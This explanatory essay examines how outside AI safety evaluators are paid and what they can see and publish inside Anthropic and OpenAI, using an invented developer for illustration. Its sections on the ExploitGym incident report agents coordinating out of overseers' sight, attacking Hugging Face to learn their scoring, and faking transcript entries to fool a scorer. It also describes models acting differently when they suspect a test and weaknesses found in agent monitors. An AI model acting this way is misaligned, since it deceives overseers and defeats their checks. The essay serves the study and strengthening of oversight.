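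In 2017 the European Union's highest court held that, under the old rules, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test implants unless they had evidence of a problem. EU law now requires surprise visits at least once every five years. Having someone else pay the auditor might not have helped, because PIP could hide its silicone before any announced visit. Osterley could likewise prepare a safer version of its chatbot for an announced audit.

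### Who pays AI evaluators now

Anthropic announced on September 18, 2026, that it would pay Accenture directly to evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

The fee may be the smaller conflict of interest. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of that revenue, far below the 10% or 15% that other fields treat as a warning sign.

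But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use Anthropic's models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude, and Anthropic announced a joint business group with the firm. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report on Claude could make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell their own services.

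As a large customer, Accenture also has reason to want Claude to be safe. But a third party in the ISO/IEC sense has no interest as a user in the product it checks, so Accenture doesn't seem to be one. In Accenture's favour, it can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Accenture also has a partnership with OpenAI, so it could probably survive the loss of Anthropic's business.

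#### The researchers' minimum conditions

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions, which are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators, and that evaluators have no other significant business with those companies and accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.

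Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. The conditions are a sensible minimum, but they don't end issuer-pays, because a company could still choose an evaluator that meets all of them and pay it a flat fee. In the invented example, Osterley's auditor received the same fee that year whatever it reported, but it risked losing the next year's contract.

#### METR's donors and social ties

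METR, the nonprofit evaluator, avoids the problem of fees by running on donations. It says on its donation page that it can't accept gifts made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. Anthropic is in talks with METR about an evaluation that METR would fund itself. Critics, including David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

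Evaluators other than METR have such ties too. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and AI company employees. People who share friends and ideas about risk may overlook the same dangers. Duflo and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial, even when they try. But in their own study, Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly once their incentives changed.

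Critics have shown that METR has these ties, but the ties alone are not evidence that a particular finding was changed. An outside team could test for such an effect by repeating some of METR's work. Some rules would also limit the risk. Kalkar and colleagues support barring people from evaluating a company if they or close relatives own shares in it. They also suggest hiding test cases with known answers among evaluators' ordinary work, to see how well evaluators perform when they don't know anyone is checking.

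METR discloses that AI companies have given it free usage and access to their models, which it needs for evaluations and research. If Osterley withdrew that access after a critical report, METR would be unable to do its job, even though Osterley had never paid it. The researchers' condition about "other reward" could cover this if it applied to access.

#### OpenAI's choice of evaluators

OpenAI picked its own evaluators as well. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls them good choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A company can choose well when the public is paying attention, but nothing obliges it to rehire the same evaluators after an unfavorable report.

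The Illinois law requires auditors to be financially independent of the developer, yet the developer hires them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the institute Brundage leads, endorsed the Illinois bill. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for audits, but only for the deeper ones, so AVERI's support is consistent with their plan. But the first audits required by law will have the same weakness as the voluntary ones.

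Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donations can support a few nonprofits, but they would be an odd way to pay for compulsory audits, because charities would cover a business cost for some of the world's richest companies.

### Separating payment from control

#### A compulsory levy

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require AI companies to pay in advance into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments. A public body would approve the budget, and an administrator independent of both the companies and the evaluators would choose who does each evaluation.

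For Osterley's chatbot, the administrator would invite bids from licensed verifiers, each with a plan setting out its tests and the access it needed. A committee would reject bidders without the right skills or security, compare costs among the rest and rotate the work between them. Osterley could object that a verifier had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose the verifier. The verifier would be paid as it completed agreed stages, and would earn no more for a pass or for finding extra faults. Part of the fund would stay in reserve for repeat tests, which neither Osterley nor the first verifier could block.

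This design partly answers Scholl's worry that assigning verifiers at random would destroy competition. Verifiers would still compete, but to impress the administrator instead of Osterley, and good past work would count in their favour.

The cost looks manageable. Brundage and colleagues put a moderate audit at $1 million or more, so 30 audits a year might cost $30 million, and repeating six of them would add $6 million. Even several times that total would be less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in its work with Accenture.

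The administrator would need enough expertise to recognise a good plan, and it might favour verifiers it already knew. Because the field is so small, it might struggle to find a qualified team without ties to the developer. Companies could also lobby the legislature to shrink the fund.

There isn't a complete precedent either. The PCAOB, which Kalkar and colleagues cite, collects compulsory fees from public companies, but it uses them to inspect auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. Gujarat's experiment is closer, because a central fund paid the auditors. But the researchers raised that money for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether polluters would pay a levy.

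Voluntary funds have a different weakness because companies can choose not to pay. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board depends on Meta to add more when the money runs out. An international agreement on garment factory safety collects fees from clothing brands on a sliding scale, but brands can decline to join.

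#### Reviews that a regulator orders

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent expert, called a "skilled person", to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. An AI regulator with the same power could order a review of Osterley's chatbot after a serious incident or a suspiciously clean audit report. These reviews would need no permanent fund, and companies that gave the regulator no cause for concern would pay nothing.

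The weakness is that the regulator has to suspect a problem first. If Osterley's auditor reported one useful answer instead of nine, officials might never order the review. The law would also need to say what justifies an order, because an official could otherwise use an expensive review to punish a company for other reasons. In Britain, the regulator sometimes lets the firm appoint the reviewer. Doing the same here would let the company choose its own auditor again, though the regulator would at least be watching.

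The regulator could order some reviews at random, without first having to suspect a problem. A one-in-five chance of a second audit would give auditors a reason to be careful even when developers still hired them.

#### User fees and public money

American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. A company can't choose a more lenient reviewer, and the agency can hire more staff when there are more applications. Similar fees could pay for CAISI or another agency to test frontier models without relying on taxpayers. But drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, so the agency mostly judges evidence the companies produced. An AI agency would also need to run its own tests.

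Fees can also make an agency dependent on the industry as a whole. Congress must renew the drug fees every five years, after the agency negotiates terms with the companies, and those terms include target dates for finishing reviews. The target dates help patients waiting for new medicines, but they can also pressure reviewers to hurry. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so under a similar system each would have more influence over the terms than a typical drug company does.

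Ordinary public funding removes the company's influence over the fee but leaves the evaluator exposed to politicians, as CAISI has been. Taxpayers would also pay to check products from which companies profit.

Governments and companies can share the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees choose and review its research, so neither funder controls the findings. The institute doesn't approve vehicles for sale, and a similar institute for AI would be better suited to developing reliable tests than to deciding whether Osterley could release a chatbot next month.

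## What outside evaluators inside AI companies have been able to see and publish

Even an evaluator paid from a neutral fund would achieve little if the company decided what the evaluator could see and publish. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. The evaluators have disclosed enough about their terms to show what they could see and how much of it became public.

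Before that, evaluators mostly tested models from outside. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query the final model and a version without guardrails through an API. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. A company that can require this approval can delay or soften a critical report, and readers can't see what changed.

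### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software using a particular flaw. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart messaged one another through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 joined in, and about 700 of those attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scoring them.

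METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent at OpenAI. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

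The extra days let the researchers correct a mistake. Until their third visit they thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a project stage, but it was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team "had to heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the team to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives the starting date as June 26, though nearly all the transcripts it read date from July 7 or later. METR didn't see OpenAI's 37-page report before it came out, so METR's involvement isn't evidence that the report is accurate.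 California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general describing the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

In July, according to The Decoder, METR said that investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Without the training incidents, the August team could describe in detail what the agents did, but it couldn't say much about whether training had taught them to do it.

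OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but the effect seems to have been small, because METR states that it noted every redaction important to its conclusions. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than 100, so METR paraphrased the rest.

More worryingly, the researchers write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but their dependence on access still influenced the report.

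### Anthropic's three tiers

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he singled out METR as a suitable evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

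"Employee-like" access is a loose standard because what employees can see depends on their role. Anthropic chose its own risk assessment teams as the comparison. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The post explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and report reasoned conclusions.

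*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

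METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Under this arrangement, Osterley's claim that its chatbot won't help anyone build a biological weapon would be checked by an evaluator whose report the company could block. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

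Accenture's work is also at an early stage. For now, the firm, which Anthropic pays, has less access and narrower publication rights than METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic does not pay.

Sources differ on whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. CNA lists all three as off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch story, lists them as things Anthropic may cut from METR's reports, which would suggest that METR can see them. The difference matters for customer data because, without access to real conversations, Osterley's auditors could test whether the chatbot would help a terrorist but couldn't check whether it already had.

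Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about limits on access. Public pressure probably helped, but no law requires these terms, so Anthropic could change them again.

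Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside big banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. All auditors work from samples, so a small team can still find serious problems if it chooses its own samples, but it can't rule out problems in what it didn't examine.

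### METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's development

Three weeks later METR published the most informative result so far from inside an AI company, under older, looser terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending on October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

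METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends quite heavily on the method, as other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

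An outsider testing only released models could easily have missed that AI progress has sped up. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support the view that progress had mostly kept its old pace, apart from one jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule that view out.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's internal writing with its public statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement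 was not false, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not lead the study, went further and wrote that they seemed to have crossed it.

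#### The dispute over redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, describe the important redactions, and say which findings relied on the redacted material.

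Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a road map" for going faster, which would make the danger worse. When METR released the report, it wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

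McCandlish's argument is partly reasonable, because a recipe for faster AI development would be dangerous to publish for the same reason that METR's finding is alarming. But METR also found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic within a year, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be especially useful.

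Instead of publishing the full report, Anthropic could show it to a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality, or to a government agency. Illinois will require the latter from 2028.

METR can publish unfavourable findings despite the redactions. In May 2026 it published its judgement that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR released its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

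### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reports that the four organisations get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests might have missed, and will choose what to investigate. METR will also check whether the company's systems can recognise such behaviour, though the two were still discussing the scope of that work. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results when it decides whether to release a model. That study could address a gap in the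 White House Accord, which doesn't require companies to delay a release after a bad finding.

Goodfire will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training, using its tools for examining a model's internal workings. It will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a specialist contractor than to an auditor.

Apollo Research has disclosed the most about the terms of its access. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They can see relevant code, training data and records, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has promised not to withhold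 it just because it is unfavourable.

Apollo can interview only staff whom OpenAI selects, and it must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. An engineer who thinks a safety test was rigged may therefore never meet an evaluator. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain the limits on its work, but OpenAI can restrict what supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

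Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which asked for much less. The criticism seems right on access, since OpenAI's own researchers don't have to agree on a list of questions before examining a model. Still, Apollo can follow models through training and internal use, which is much more access than querying a finished model through an API.

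| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face review | METR at Anthropic, study of AI progress | METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Apollo Research at OpenAI, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files from agreed dates | Internal data, unreleased models' scores and about 15 interviews | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
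| Staff | 3 | Equal to about 2.5 full-time | 6 | 6 |
| Duration | 6 days | 11 weeks | Since October 2026 | 4 months |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free credits | None, but free use of models | None, under METR's policy | Unclear |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict supporting evidence |

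### Limits that access doesn't remove

Even if Osterley gave its auditors every document and let them publish every word, they would still have to decide what the evidence proved, and the science for that is young. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra's warning carries some weight because Cotra works for the evaluator with the best access in the industry.

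Good test results may also not carry over to real use. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR warns that its estimate could overstate the acceleration if other kinds of work haven't sped up as much. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far above the measured rise in the pace of progress. Mistakes in tests can also mislead. In ExploitGym, an agent's failure on an impossible task did not show that it lacked hacking skills.

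#### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove the model changed its behaviour in all of them, but Apollo found in earlier work with OpenAI that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do.

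Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, which is a good argument for putting evaluators inside companies. An outsider has to stage a test, while an embedded evaluator can look through records of what models did when employees used them for ordinary work. Apollo's pilot includes this kind of review. Reviewing records doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may also suspect a test during real work, but a suspicious model that behaves well all the time would at least be doing what its developer wanted.

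#### Findings that expire and scarce evaluators

METR's review of the August risk report covered the models Anthropic had on July 15 and came out on November 5. The Indian Express reports that between those dates, Anthropic finished training at least two internal models more powerful than those, one in August and September and another in September and October. When the review came out, a certificate dated July 15 would have described the company's third most capable system at best.

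Permanent access would shorten that gap, but it requires staff. METR now has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it borrowed a Redwood researcher for the Hugging Face review. Brundage and colleagues estimate that Apollo had at most 20 employees in January 2026, so a team of six could be close to a third of the organisation. METR received commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money may not be the main obstacle. Under the accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI must also find outside auditors by December 31, and few organisations have done this work.

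### AI systems as auditors

A small team can audit more by using AI for some of the work, as METR already does. An AI auditor could also resend the 500 hostile requests to Osterley's chatbot overnight after every update, which would help with findings that go out of date.

How much an AI auditor adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the developer. Suppose that Osterley's own check misses 10% of faults and the AI auditor also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss a given fault 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If their errors are correlated, the formula is:

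P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

p is the share of faults that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between the checks' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same faults. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the share of faults that both checks miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, 55 would get past both checks, compared with 10 if the errors were independent.

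The AI auditor would miss 55% of the faults that Osterley had already missed, which are the ones Osterley needs an auditor to find. A much worse auditor would do better if its errors were independent of Osterley's. If it missed half of all faults, only 5% would get past both checks.

An AI auditor is likely to make the same errors as the system it is checking if both run on the same model or on models trained on similar data. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI gave METR free API credits and unusually high usage limits so that it could analyse the transcripts quickly. This suggests that OpenAI's models read at least some of the transcripts, which came from other OpenAI models. METR found its AI classifier especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, and had to merge the two categories.

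AI systems can also mislead their auditors. Agents in the July incident researched ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successfully faked entries, all of them small. An AI auditor that trusted those transcripts would have repeated the agents' false account. METR also spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems they use to monitor their agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

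Humans share blind spots too, especially when they have the same training and friends, so measuring the overlap would be more useful than banning AI auditors. A regulator could plant 200 known faults in a test version of Osterley's chatbot and run both the developer's check and the AI auditor on it. If each missed 20 and their errors were independent, about two faults should get past both. If 11 got past both, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.5, and the regulator could require an auditor built on a different company's model, or send people to look where both checks had failed.
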